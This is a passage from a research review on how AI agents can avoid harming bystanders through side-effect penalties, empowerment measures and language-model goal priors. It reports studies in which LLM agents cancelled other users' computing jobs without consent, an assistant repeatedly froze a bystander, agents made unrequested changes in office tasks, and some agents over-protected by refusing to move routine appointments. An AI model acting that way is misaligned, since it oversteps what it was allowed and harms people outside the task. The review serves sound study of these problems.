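Here s₀ is the agent's starting state, so the agent gets no credit for leaving anyone better off than before. A third version uses the lowest V(s) of any value function with a probability above zero. This protects someone with a rare need, provided one of those value functions represents that need.

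The versions behave differently in a small world with one doll. Six agents enter by different doors, and each wants to play with the doll. The first must decide where to leave it. With the plain sum, the first agent puts the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case version, it minimises the distance between the doll and the agent farthest from it. With the losses-only version, it leaves the doll where it was, because any move would take the doll farther from the sixth agent. The comparison agent from the kitchen example leaves the doll at its own door.

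The losses-only version comes closest to a side-effect penalty, but it has two gaps. It compares each person's total value, so a robot could ruin the carpenter's chisel and make up for it by bringing the timber closer. It also measures losses relative to the starting state. If the carpenter glued a chair while the robot was working, the robot could break the chair without bringing the carpenter's value below its starting level. The 2020 penalty would count that loss because it uses an inaction baseline. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues left such baselines to later work.

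The agent receives the extra term only when it finishes, so it may prefer never to finish if it expects the term to be negative. The researchers proved that the agent will finish if rewards are not discounted, every step has a negative reward and finishing is always possible. Under these conditions, working forever gives a total reward of negative infinity, which is worse than any penalty for finishing.

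### The key in Craft World

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being considerate in Craft World, a gridworld where agents make boxes. Making a box requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second can never finish and loses 100 points. In one experiment, both agents work at the same time. The second is a bystander that follows a fixed routine, and the first adds α₂ times the second agent's reward to its own.

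| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | First agent's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent also lets the second use the key first, which lowers the first agent's score by another 8 points and raises the second's by 8, leaving the total unchanged.

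The first agent knew what the second wanted, but it could have made the same choice with much less information. If α₂ is 1 and the first agent assigns probability q to the second needing the key, returning it is worthwhile when 90q exceeds 1, or when q is above about 0.011. When the first agent gives up so little by helping and the second could lose so much, a crude goal prior leads to the same action as an accurate one. Learning the prior matters more when these two amounts are closer, as they are with the pallet and the workbench.

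Putting more weight on others can lower the two agents' average return. In a version where the agents take turns, the first can also carry extra wood to the factory for the second, but loses 12 points by doing so. If α₂ is high enough, the first agent does this even though the second could have fetched the wood itself and lost 12 points or fewer.

The researchers also tried a variant that protects people's ability to start particular tasks, without assigning values to the outcomes. An agent uses a key to collect a package and must then leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents are equally likely to need it next, but some can't enter every room. With α₂ = 1, the agent leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. With α₂ = 5, it chooses a room that four can enter. With α₂ = 25, it takes the key to the common area, which all five can use.

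A learned prior could reverse the last decision. The common area helps only agent E, who can't enter the other two rooms. At α₂ = 25 and equal probabilities, including E is worth 25 × 0.2 = 5 points, which is enough to justify the longer walk. At α₂ = 5 it is worth 1 point, which is not enough. If past records showed that E collects a package on only 2% of occasions, including E would be worth 0.5 points even at α₂ = 25. The agent would then skip the longer walk, and E would be unable to reach the key on the rare occasions when a package came.

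### Where the distribution comes from

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not try to obtain a realistic P(V). In most of their experiments the agent knows the other agents' value functions, and in the rest it chooses among a handful. They assume an agent could acquire the distribution by watching the environment, becoming familiar with it over time, or using simulation or crowdsourcing. The methods for learning from behaviour and from the observed state would fit the first two suggestions, but they didn't connect those methods to their objective. They warn that an inaccurate distribution may lead the agent to neglect or harm people.

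Even with an accurate description of each person, an agent still needs a way to weigh them against each other. The researchers' garden example shows how the agent's behavior depends on that weighting. Three agents walk to an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to one of them, who loses 20 points if anybody walks through it. An agent that gives the gardener a caring coefficient of 0 walks through the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it walks around. With a coefficient of 10 it loses 50 points by building a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path.

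The fence prevents the third agent's crossing, which would make the gardener lose 20 points. If we ignore the extra steps, the fence is therefore worth giving up 50 points for once the caring coefficient exceeds 2.5. But a person's behaviour doesn't determine the scale of their value function. If an observer wrote the gardener's value function on a scale ten times as large, each crossing would reduce it by 200 points, and an agent with a coefficient of 1 would build the fence. The choice of scale therefore partly determines whom the agent protects. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem. They suggest correcting for scale through the caring coefficients, but acknowledge that the right values may be difficult to determine.

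In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) return to the question of how to combine people's interests. Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems fit the diversity of human values. They apply P(V) to subgroups as well as individuals, each with its own caring coefficient. They also propose two further ways to combine value functions, but report no new experiments. One is the generalised Gini rule from welfare economics, which gives more weight to people with lower expected returns. The other is a vote among the value functions within a subgroup.

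Suppose a robot can leave its pallet in one of two places. The first gives the carpenter a value of 0.2 and a courier 1.0, while the second gives them 0.6 and 0.5. The first place has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1, but the second scores higher, 0.53 to 0.47, under a Gini rule that gives two thirds of the weight to whoever is worse off.

The Gini rule needs more information than addition does. Adding 1 to all of the carpenter's values raises both sums by 1, so the robot's choice under addition stays the same. But the Gini rule would now treat the courier as worse off in both places and choose the first. Voting avoids the problem of scale if it uses only each person's ranking of the options, but it then ignores how much anyone stands to lose, which a side-effect penalty is supposed to measure.

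### The designer's hidden reward

A prior over reward functions can also describe uncertainty about what the agent's own designer wants. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) treats side effects as an assistance game, in which an assistant tries to maximise a reward function that only a human knows. In the paper's version, the assistant starts with a prior over reward functions. At some later step the human announces the true one, and the assistant optimises it from then on.

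The difficult question is what to do before the announcement. If the announcement comes with probability p at each step, the best policy until then maximises

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. E averages over the prior. The first term is the reward that the assistant can expect now, and the second measures how well it could still do after learning the truth. The second term does the same work as the sum in the future-task formula.

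Turner and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to a side-effect penalty with a weight of p/(1 − p), the odds of an announcement at each step. For p = 0.1 the weight is 0.11, and for p = 0.5 it is 1. This gives the weight a meaning, whereas designers had previously tuned it by trial and error. They also state that the weight grows as the expected correction moves further into the future, but the formula implies the opposite. As p approaches 0, so does p/(1 − p), and the assistant maximises its average expected reward.

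To test the idea, the researchers compared an agent penalised using attainable utility preservation with an unpenalised one. Both worked for ten steps, and then the researchers scored how well each could do on a reward function it had never seen. In a world where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, the penalised agent scored higher on 78% of 1,000 random reward functions. In a world with a pacing human, it scored higher on only 49%, and the researchers weren't sure why. The penalised agent had a large advantage in both worlds when the reward function explicitly penalised the side effect.

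The hidden reward belongs to the designer, who is in much the same position as a user. This affects the penalty because the designer will eventually tell the assistant what to do, whereas a bystander may never speak to it. The assistant will also carry out the designer's wishes itself, so V_R depends on the assistant's abilities, and a robot that can later lift pallets off the workbench has little reason to keep it clear. The game protects the carpenter only if the prior gives enough weight to reward functions in which the designer cares whether the carpenter loses a morning's work.

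Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the prior over the designer's reward function is also hard to specify. They suggest that existing penalties work reasonably well whatever that prior is. Their 78% result offers some support for this, but the result with the pacing human suggests that the claim may not hold in worlds with other people in them.

### Protecting influence without a list of goals

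Researchers on empowerment avoid the prior altogether. They have the agent protect or increase a person's influence over what happens next, whatever the person wants to do with it. The standard definition is

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

A is a sequence of T actions by the person, and S_T is the state that results. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about S_T, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If each sequence leads to a definite state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight states has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Someone whose actions don't affect the state has 0 bits, even if the surroundings keep changing.

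*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used empowerment to help users. In the paper's gridworld, heavy blocks surround a simulated person, and an assistant can move the blocks but can't see where the person wants to go. One assistant inferred the goal from the person's movements, and another increased the person's empowerment. With the person in the centre of the grid, the results over 100 trials were as follows.

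| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, neither of them true | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so the two remained stuck. The empowerment assistant was slower but always succeeded. In a separate study, 20 people landed a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. They succeeded in 17% of attempts with an ordinary copilot and in 33% with one whose training also rewarded an approximation of empowerment.

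When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering instead of letting it land. A landed spacecraft has few possible futures, but the user wants it to land. The same conflict would arise with a bystander who wants to do something irreversible. For example, if a carpenter wants to glue a chair, an agent that tried to keep the carpenter's options open might take away the glue.

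Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, proposed a simpler measure than empowerment, called choice. It counts the states that another agent can reach within n steps, or measures how varied those states are. Choice depends on how the other agent actually behaves, rather than on the best possible way of choosing actions, so a helper can estimate it by watching, without a simulator. In a game of tag, helpers trained to increase another agent's choice protected it from its pursuers better than helpers trained on that agent's own reward.

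The measure can also make a helper obstructive. In one gridworld, an apple lies at the end of a dead-end corridor. When the helper looked only a short way ahead and gave enough weight to the future, it stood in the entrance and kept the other agent out, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go. A longer horizon prevented this. With Du and colleagues' method, which Franzmeyer and colleagues ran for comparison, the helper instead blocked the corridor at the longer horizons.

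*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) continued this line of work with another approximation of empowerment, again to help a human without modeling the human's goals. As Yang and colleagues point out, all three projects study one assistant helping one person, or add other agents only as adversaries. None tests whether helping the user harms a bystander.

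Using empowerment doesn't fully avoid the choice of a prior. Suppose a bystander can reach eight places in the workshop, including the bench. A robot can leave its pallet where it blocks either the bench or two corners that nobody uses. Blocking the bench leaves seven places, or 2.81 bits of empowerment, and blocking the corners leaves six places, or 2.58 bits, so a robot that protects empowerment blocks the bench. Equal weights on all eight places lead to the same choice. With a learned prior that gives 0.6 to the bench and shares the rest equally, the robot would block the corners, because their combined probability is 0.11. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues object more generally that a measure like empowerment may respond to features that people have no interest in controlling.

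Empowerment captures one kind of harm that equal weights on reachable states can miss. If the robot locks up the tools and fetches them whenever it judges that the carpenter needs them, the carpenter may still get every tool, but this now depends on the robot's decisions. Yang and colleagues argue that a measure of influence should count this as a loss, because the person's own actions no longer produce the result.

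### Measuring what bystanders lose

Yang and colleagues placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in five-by-five grids. The user and the bystander walk to their own goals, and a new goal appears each time they reach one. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. The researchers trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach an inferred goal. They compared the bystander's empowerment beside each of these assistants with its empowerment beside one that acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability.

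| What the assistant can do | Layouts where the bystander lost empowerment: assistant increases the user's empowerment | Layouts where the bystander lost empowerment: assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

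The two objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable assistants. The assistant that worked towards the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with its task. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it already allowed for interruptions and had less reason to prevent them.

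The bystander also lost influence in other ways. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, boxes trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never let it out because the user's goal never appeared there. A penalty that compares the outcome with inaction would not discourage leaving the bystander trapped, since it would also have stayed trapped if the assistant had done nothing. Yang and colleagues count this as a loss because an assistant that moves boxes at random would sometimes have opened the corner.

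The percentages depend on the use of a random assistant as the standard. If the random assistant also sometimes freezes the bystander, the standard is lower in the last row than in the others, which could explain part of the low 27%. The layout generator also surrounds the user with boxes so that the assistant has something to rearrange, and the study estimates influence over only three steps. Because the layouts were the same for both objectives, the figures are good evidence that the assistant's objective affects bystanders, but they can't be used to estimate how often a household robot would get in a visitor's way.

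Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the assistant increases the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before a goal counted. In 106 of these, the assistant that considered only the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose significantly, and the user's fell significantly.

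The researchers weighted the user and the bystander equally for convenience, and they say that nobody knows the correct weights. This brings back the problem of comparing people, although empowerment at least measures everyone's influence in the same unit, bits. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a room full of strangers.

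No assistant in the study inferred the bystander's goal. The assistants that did so much damage under goal inference were working only on the user's goal, so the 49% to 96% is not evidence of how a learned prior over bystanders' goals would perform. Researchers could test this in the same layouts by adding a penalty based on P(g) and the bystander's own value functions, with P(g) learned from how earlier bystanders behaved. They would need to measure the bystander's reward as well as empowerment, because an assistant with a learned prior would deliberately block places that bystanders rarely want, which might reduce their empowerment while helping most of them to reach their goals. They would also need to report results separately for bystanders with unusual goals, since those bystanders would be the ones harmed.

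### When everyone has an agent

If bystanders had their own agents, those agents could state what the bystanders want, and nobody would have to infer it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how well language-model agents perform when they share a resource but serve different users. They ran up to five models on 77 scenarios and compared teams of separate agents with a single coordinator that served everybody. In one environment, researchers' agents shared an overnight budget for computing jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a team whose members could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator.

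Many failures occurred even though a user had clearly stated a wish. In another environment, a group orders food or books a trip together, and one user makes an explicit request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of the completed team episodes, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. When the agent had the request in view, the order met it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it did not. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the order met the request in 73% of these episodes, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the check.

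A good result for the group can hide losses for its members. In the computing environment, agents based on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or reduced other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher overall than episodes of the same scenario without it. A designer who chose caring coefficients only to maximise the total would have no reason to discourage it.

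Nearly everyone affected in these tests uses an agent. The exceptions are in a fully booked clinic, where agents for urgent patients have to move other patients' routine appointments. The displaced patients have no agent, so they are bystanders. The researchers counted an episode as a success for an urgent patient only if that patient was seen in time and the displaced patient got a new appointment.

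When Opus 5's agents failed an urgent patient, they often booked a later day instead of displacing anyone. Instructions that ruled out such alternatives and told the agents to act on what they heard raised the success rate from 71% to 95%. An agent that refuses to displace anybody protects bystanders too much, because moving a routine appointment is usually a small loss and missing an urgent one can be a large one. A goal prior could help the agent distinguish a routine check-up that can wait from one that the patient has arranged a week around, but none of the agents in the study used one.

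## Language models as a source of likely goals, from 2023

A robot that has never seen anyone use a workshop can use a language model to generate likely goals for the people there. Most of the research concerns the goals of a user or a teammate. The same steps would work for a bystander, except that a bystander may never talk to the robot.

### From a description to a decision

Suppose the robot again has a pallet to put down. The short route saves 2 points but blocks the workbench. With a penalty weight of 10, the robot takes the detour only if P(bench) is above 0.2. It has no record of earlier visitors.

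The designer first describes the scene in words. It is Monday morning in a shared workshop, with a workbench and a bandsaw to the left of the door, and a sink and a timber rack to the right. A chair with a loose leg is on the floor. The designer then asks the language model to imagine one visitor and say what they have come to do.

A program sends this prompt 50 times at temperature 1, where the model samples each answer according to its own probabilities. The program then groups the answers by the state the visitor would need to reach. "Glue the chair leg" and "repair some furniture" go in the same group because both require a clear bench. Grouping also turns each answer into a condition the robot can check, which it needs to compute V_g(s). The share of answers in each group becomes P(g).

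A visitor then comes in and turns right. Suppose people turn towards their goal 90% of the time. The visitor then asks whether there is any wood glue. Suppose someone who wants the bench would ask this with probability 0.3, and anyone else with probability 0.02. A model of noisily rational behaviour could supply the probabilities for the turn, and the language model could estimate those for the question. Bayes' theorem gives the following results.

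| Goal | Answers out of 50 | P(g) at the start | After the right turn | After the question about glue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work at the bench | 31 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Wash something at the sink | 9 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Fetch timber | 6 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Use the bandsaw | 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The expected penalty for blocking the bench is 6.2 points at the start, so the robot plans the detour. The penalty falls to 1.8 after the right turn, which makes the short route slightly better. It rises to 7.7 after the question, so the robot takes the detour if it hasn't put the pallet down yet.

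The designer could instead prompt the model once for a list of goals with a probability for each. This takes less compute, but the listed probabilities may differ from the shares that repeated sampling would give. The 0.62 estimated from 50 samples has a standard error of about 0.07. More samples would reduce that error, but the designer still wouldn't know whether real visitors resemble the imagined ones. The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. If the designer asked for the most likely goal, the model might output "work at the bench" all 50 times, and the other three goals would get a probability of 0.

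### Goals that nobody listed in advance

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that learns its user's goals through conversation. In earlier assistance games, the human has one fixed goal from a known set. Ma and colleagues replaced that goal with a changing set of goals written as ordinary sentences. A user might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and then rule out dairy.

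The method, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), has a language model propose new sets of goals after each round of conversation, including goals the user has only implied. The model then removes sets that no longer fit and ranks the rest. In one version, it picks the most likely set. In the other, it compares the sets in pairs. Each comparison adds two to the more likely set's wins and two to the other set's losses, with separate rules for ties. The program then estimates each set's win rate as wins divided by wins plus losses, and keeps the sets whose win rate is high and reasonably certain.

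A win rate can't serve directly as P(g). Suppose the bench beats the sink and the timber rack, and the sink beats the timber rack. The win rates are 1, 0.5 and 0, whether the bench is slightly more likely than the sink or a hundred times more likely. A penalty depends on that difference, and if it used win rates as P(g), it would give no protection to a goal that lost every comparison.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions with five options each. When they gave the model 20 candidates that included four rephrasings of the right answer, pairwise comparison put a correct one first every time. Asking directly for the most likely candidate worked 59% to 63% of the time, and asking for a probability distribution worked 56% to 61% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison fell to 33%, about the same as the other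 methods. The questions were about facts rather than people's goals, but the drop suggests that proposing the right candidate can be much harder than recognising it.

In simulated grocery shopping, household robotics and programming, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it. Language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring. On small subsets, their scores for the results correlated with human ratings at 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for household robotics.

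*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) describes BALI, a cooking robot that infers a user's goal from both words and actions. The user expresses a vague wish, such as "something sweet and healthy", and starts to cook. A language model keeps a list of dishes that fit the wish and the actions so far, and scores how well each possible action would serve each dish. The robot looks a few steps ahead, takes the first action of the best sequence, and then updates the list. A bystander may say nothing to the robot, in which case it could use only their actions.

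The researchers ran 967 simulated meals based on 30 recipes, which took an average of 23 steps. The robot didn't know the list of recipes in the main test. The table shows how many unnecessary steps it took, and how often the right dish was its best guess or among its best three.

| Method | Unnecessary steps per meal | Best guess correct | Right dish in best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model given the user's wish | 13.1 | 56% | 87% |
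| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% | 87% |
| GOOD | 13.4 | 57% | 90% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% | 98% |
| BALI with questions and a larger model | 3.1 | 79% | 99% |

Without questions, BALI's best guess was hardly better than GOOD's. But a side-effect penalty can protect several goals at once, so the last column matters more for bystanders. The simulated users never made mistakes or changed their minds, which made them easier to predict than real visitors. Ghose and colleagues also tried the system with three people from their own research group.

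BALI asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs the cost of interrupting:

−Σ p(g) · log p(g) > C · log n

The left side is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, which is 0 when the robot is sure and log n when n goals are equally likely. C is the burden of interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls. In the workshop, the four starting probabilities give an entropy of 1.06 (with natural logarithms) and log 4 is 1.39, so the robot would ask if C were below 0.77.

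This rule would often make a robot interrupt bystanders for no benefit. After the visitor turns right, much of the uncertainty is about whether they want the sink or the timber. The answer doesn't affect where the robot should leave the pallet, since neither route blocks those places. A robot using a side-effect penalty should ask only when an answer could change what it does, and should probably set C higher for bystanders, who get nothing for answering.

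### Models that write the planning problem

A language model can also describe a situation in a form that an ordinary planning program can use. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, LIRAS. A model that handles text and images reads the instructions and writes code specifying the objects, the possible actions and the person's possible goals. It also converts each picture into a list of facts. A separate program then assumes the person is noisily rational and applies Bayes' theorem to the actions.

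LIRAS observes strangers it doesn't serve, much as a robot would watch bystanders. In one task, a student walks around a campus with several food trucks, some of them out of sight, and LIRAS infers which food the student wants and what they believe. Its answers about wants correlated at 0.75 with people's average judgements. OpenAI's o3, a larger model that answered directly, reached 0.45. When Ying and colleagues kept the code but had the language model draw the conclusions itself, the correlation fell to 0.19, so most of LIRAS's success came from the Bayesian program.

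In another set of tasks, a player walks through a maze towards one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and a single sentence about the keys can change which goal seems likely. If each key opens only one door, people judge from the player's route that gem B is the likely goal. If they learn that keys are reusable, they judge gems A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's inferences changed in the same way, while the models it was compared with still rated gem B most likely. Across the five versions of the maze, LIRAS's correlations with human judgements were between 0.74 and 0.79. These correlations measure agreement with people, so they don't show how often LIRAS would identify a real visitor's goal.

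LIRAS starts with equal probabilities for all the goals on its list. The language model therefore determines which goals have a nonzero prior probability, and later evidence adjusts those probabilities. In the workshop, the designer's list had twenty goals, so P(bench) was 0.05 and the robot blocked the bench. If a language model listed only the four goals in the table, P(bench) would be 0.25 and the robot would take the detour.

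The Bayesian step depends on how likely a person's actions are under each goal, and calculating this can mean solving a planning problem for every goal. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate it instead. In the paper's task, a person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each can see a target picture of the structure from only one side. The language model predicts what the person would do under each of four possible targets, compares the predictions with what the person did, and updates the targets' probabilities, which start at 0.25 each.

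Five graduate students tried the system and needed an average of 5.2 steps with goal inference and 6.4 without it. With so few people, this difference is only weak evidence that goal inference helped. The probability of the true target rose after each of the two updates. A robot trained by reinforcement learning did much worse, and four of the five participants gave up on it. The participants were the robot's partners rather than bystanders and could talk to it, and the researchers supplied the four targets. The useful idea for bystanders is that a language model can replace the most computationally demanding part of the calculation.

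### How well models use what they see

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested whether models improve their estimates of someone's goal as they see more of that person's actions. They gave each model the rules of a small world, a list of possible goals and some of the actions in a plan. The model then scored each goal, with the scores adding up to 1. The worlds included stacking blocks and delivering packages, and the average problem had about 14 possible goals. No people took part, but the setup resembles a robot watching a bystander because the models only observed.

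For comparison, the researchers used a conventional method based on landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take. It scores a goal by the fraction of its landmarks that have occurred. In the table, an answer counts as correct if the true goal has the highest score or ties for it.

| Method | Correct with 10% of actions seen | Correct with all actions seen | Goals tied for first at 10% |
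|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 99% | 1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% | 0.1 |

GPT-4o barely improved with more evidence. In the worked example, a model like this might keep P(bench) near 0.62 whatever the visitor did. Qwen often returned no usable answer. GPT-OSS did better than the landmark method at 10%, but partly because it named almost five goals at a time. On average, 28% of the goals it ranked first were correct, compared with 39% for the landmark method.

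Models sometimes gave every goal on the list the same probability. GPT-OSS did this in one problem, treating the observed actions as uninformative because they couldn't follow directly from one another. The prompt had not explained that some actions were missing from the record. GPT-4o once named facts that distinguished the goals but still gave them all the same score. In a problem with twenty goals, equal scores are 0.05 each, so a robot that relied on them would be using the same arbitrary prior that the language model was meant to replace.

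Equal scores are reasonable when the evidence fits every goal equally well. Committing to one goal too early can be worse for a bystander than scoring the goals too evenly. In one problem, GPT-5.4 correctly narrowed the list to four goals, including the true one, and then committed to a wrong one. A robot that did this would stop protecting the person's true goal.

Gusmão and colleagues found that models also gave less weight to goals in the middle of the list, and that GPT-4o favoured the first. A designer could reduce this bias by averaging the scores over several shuffles of the list. The researchers had each model give its scores before its reasoning, and they suggest that putting the reasoning first might help models use evidence better.

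### Reading out a model's prior

A model's stated probabilities may differ from those it uses to make predictions. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method from psychology that infers a prior from a chain of ordinary predictions. To estimate GPT-4's prior for men's lifespans, they gave it a man's current age and asked it to predict his age at death. If it answered 78, a program drew a new current age at random between 1 and 78 and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each and used the final answers as samples from the prior.

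The same method could be used for goals. Write h for a goal and d for a clue, such as the visitor carrying paint brushes. In each round, a program draws a clue from p(d | h), the probability of that clue under the current goal. The language model sees the clue and answers with a new goal, h′. Suppose it answers by sampling from its posterior p(h′ | d), and the current goals are already distributed according to its prior. The new goals then have the distribution

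Σ p(h′ | d) · p(d) = p(h′), summed over all clues d

The prior therefore stays the same from one round to the next. Under mild conditions, the chain also reaches the prior from any starting point, so the designer doesn't have to guess it in advance.

When Zhu and Griffiths used coin flips, the chains settled on probabilities of heads close to 0 or 1, much as they do with people. The recovered priors also helped to explain GPT-4's judgements about causes. Its judgements about what prevents an effect correlated at 0.79 with a Bayesian model that used the recovered prior, and at 0.72 with one that used equal weights. For judgements about what produces an effect, the recovered prior raised the correlation only from 0.85 to 0.86.

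The method depends on the model sampling its answers, but some models may always choose the most probable one. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) returns to the coin-flip task and proposes a way to tell which of the two a model does. For example, suppose a model's prior is 0.7 for the bench and 0.3 for the sink. Visitors to the bench carry tools 80% of the time and brushes 20% of the time, and these figures are reversed for visitors to the sink. If the model samples, the chain gives the bench 0.7. If it always picks the more probable goal, it answers "bench" for tools and "sink" for brushes, and the chain gives each goal 0.5, so the designer would read out a prior that the model doesn't have.

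*AutoElicit* (2024) describes a related check for prediction tasks, which reconstructs the prior implied by a model's predictions and compares it with the prior the model gives when prompted. Both methods can reveal a model's assumptions, but they may still be wrong about the people who use a particular workshop.

### Whose goals the prior contains

A prior from a language model reflects what people have written, how the developer trained the model afterwards, and how the designer described the scene. It may give too little weight to visitors whose work rarely appears in writing. For example, someone who comes in only to empty the bins may be missing from all 50 answers.

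Researchers have studied this problem mainly by asking models to answer surveys as members of different groups. This evidence is indirect, because an opinion about politics or trust is different from what someone wants to do in a room, and the respondents are neither users nor bystanders. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback leaned left compared with demographic groups in the United States and poorly reflected the views of people aged 65 and over. Later studies also examined how much people within a group differ from each other, which matters more for a goal prior.

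Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared models with 10,000 real answers to the World Values Survey from twelve countries. Each model predicted each answer from a short description of the respondent, including age, sex, country, religion and general values. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the model reproduces the full spread of opinion, and 0 means it gives everyone the same answer.

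The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which has learned only to continue text, had a ratio of 1.22. After it was trained to follow instructions, its ratio fell to 0.59 and its accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The most accurate model in the study, which was further trained on the survey itself, predicted 58% of answers correctly and had a ratio of 0.50. Its ratio was 0.70 to 0.87 for Western, industrialised countries but 0.11 for Nigeria. High accuracy doesn't require much variety, because always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 53% of the time.

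A model that gives its single best guess for each person should lose some spread, since a short description can't explain all the differences between people. Sampling should restore that spread, but when Ziaei raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the most accurate model changed fewer than 4% of its answers, and its ratio rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. The workshop calculation may therefore understate how much visitors differ, because it relies on repeated sampling to measure this. Mixing in answers from a model without this training helped somewhat, raising the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 in a separate part of the data, where Nigeria's ratio reached 0.36.

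Goals have no natural order, so these ratios don't translate directly into values of P(g). The effect on a penalty could still be large. Suppose flattening squares the workshop probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The bench would rise from 0.62 to 0.88 and the bandsaw would fall from 0.08 to 0.015. The robot would then give up at most 0.15 points to keep the bandsaw accessible, instead of 0.8.

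Other methods preserve more variety. *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) compares several on questions about economic competition and satisfaction with the political system. Some put most of their predictions on a few options, while the paper's own method came closer to the spread of human answers. But varied answers can still be inaccurate. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) tests having a model consider several points of view before it answers for a particular person. The answers became more diverse but were still only slightly better than random guesses.

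A prior can also be right for visitors on average but wrong for some of them. *Population Fidelity* (2026) therefore measures whether models reproduce both the answers within each group and the differences between groups. In the workshop, the prior of 0.18 for the sink might be correct on average even though 40% of evening visitors are painters who need it. If blocking the sink saved 2 points, a robot that used 0.18 all day would block it in the evening, when most of the people who need it are there. Adding the time of day to the prompt might help, but only if the model can predict how evening visitors differ.

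### Unauthorised changes in office tasks

Even an agent with an accurate idea of what others want may not act on it. The agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested often failed to follow an explicit request they could see. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures a related failure in agents that handle email, calendars and support tickets. In each of its 201 tasks, an agent can do what the user asked and also change something else. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on an internal ticket about the same incident.

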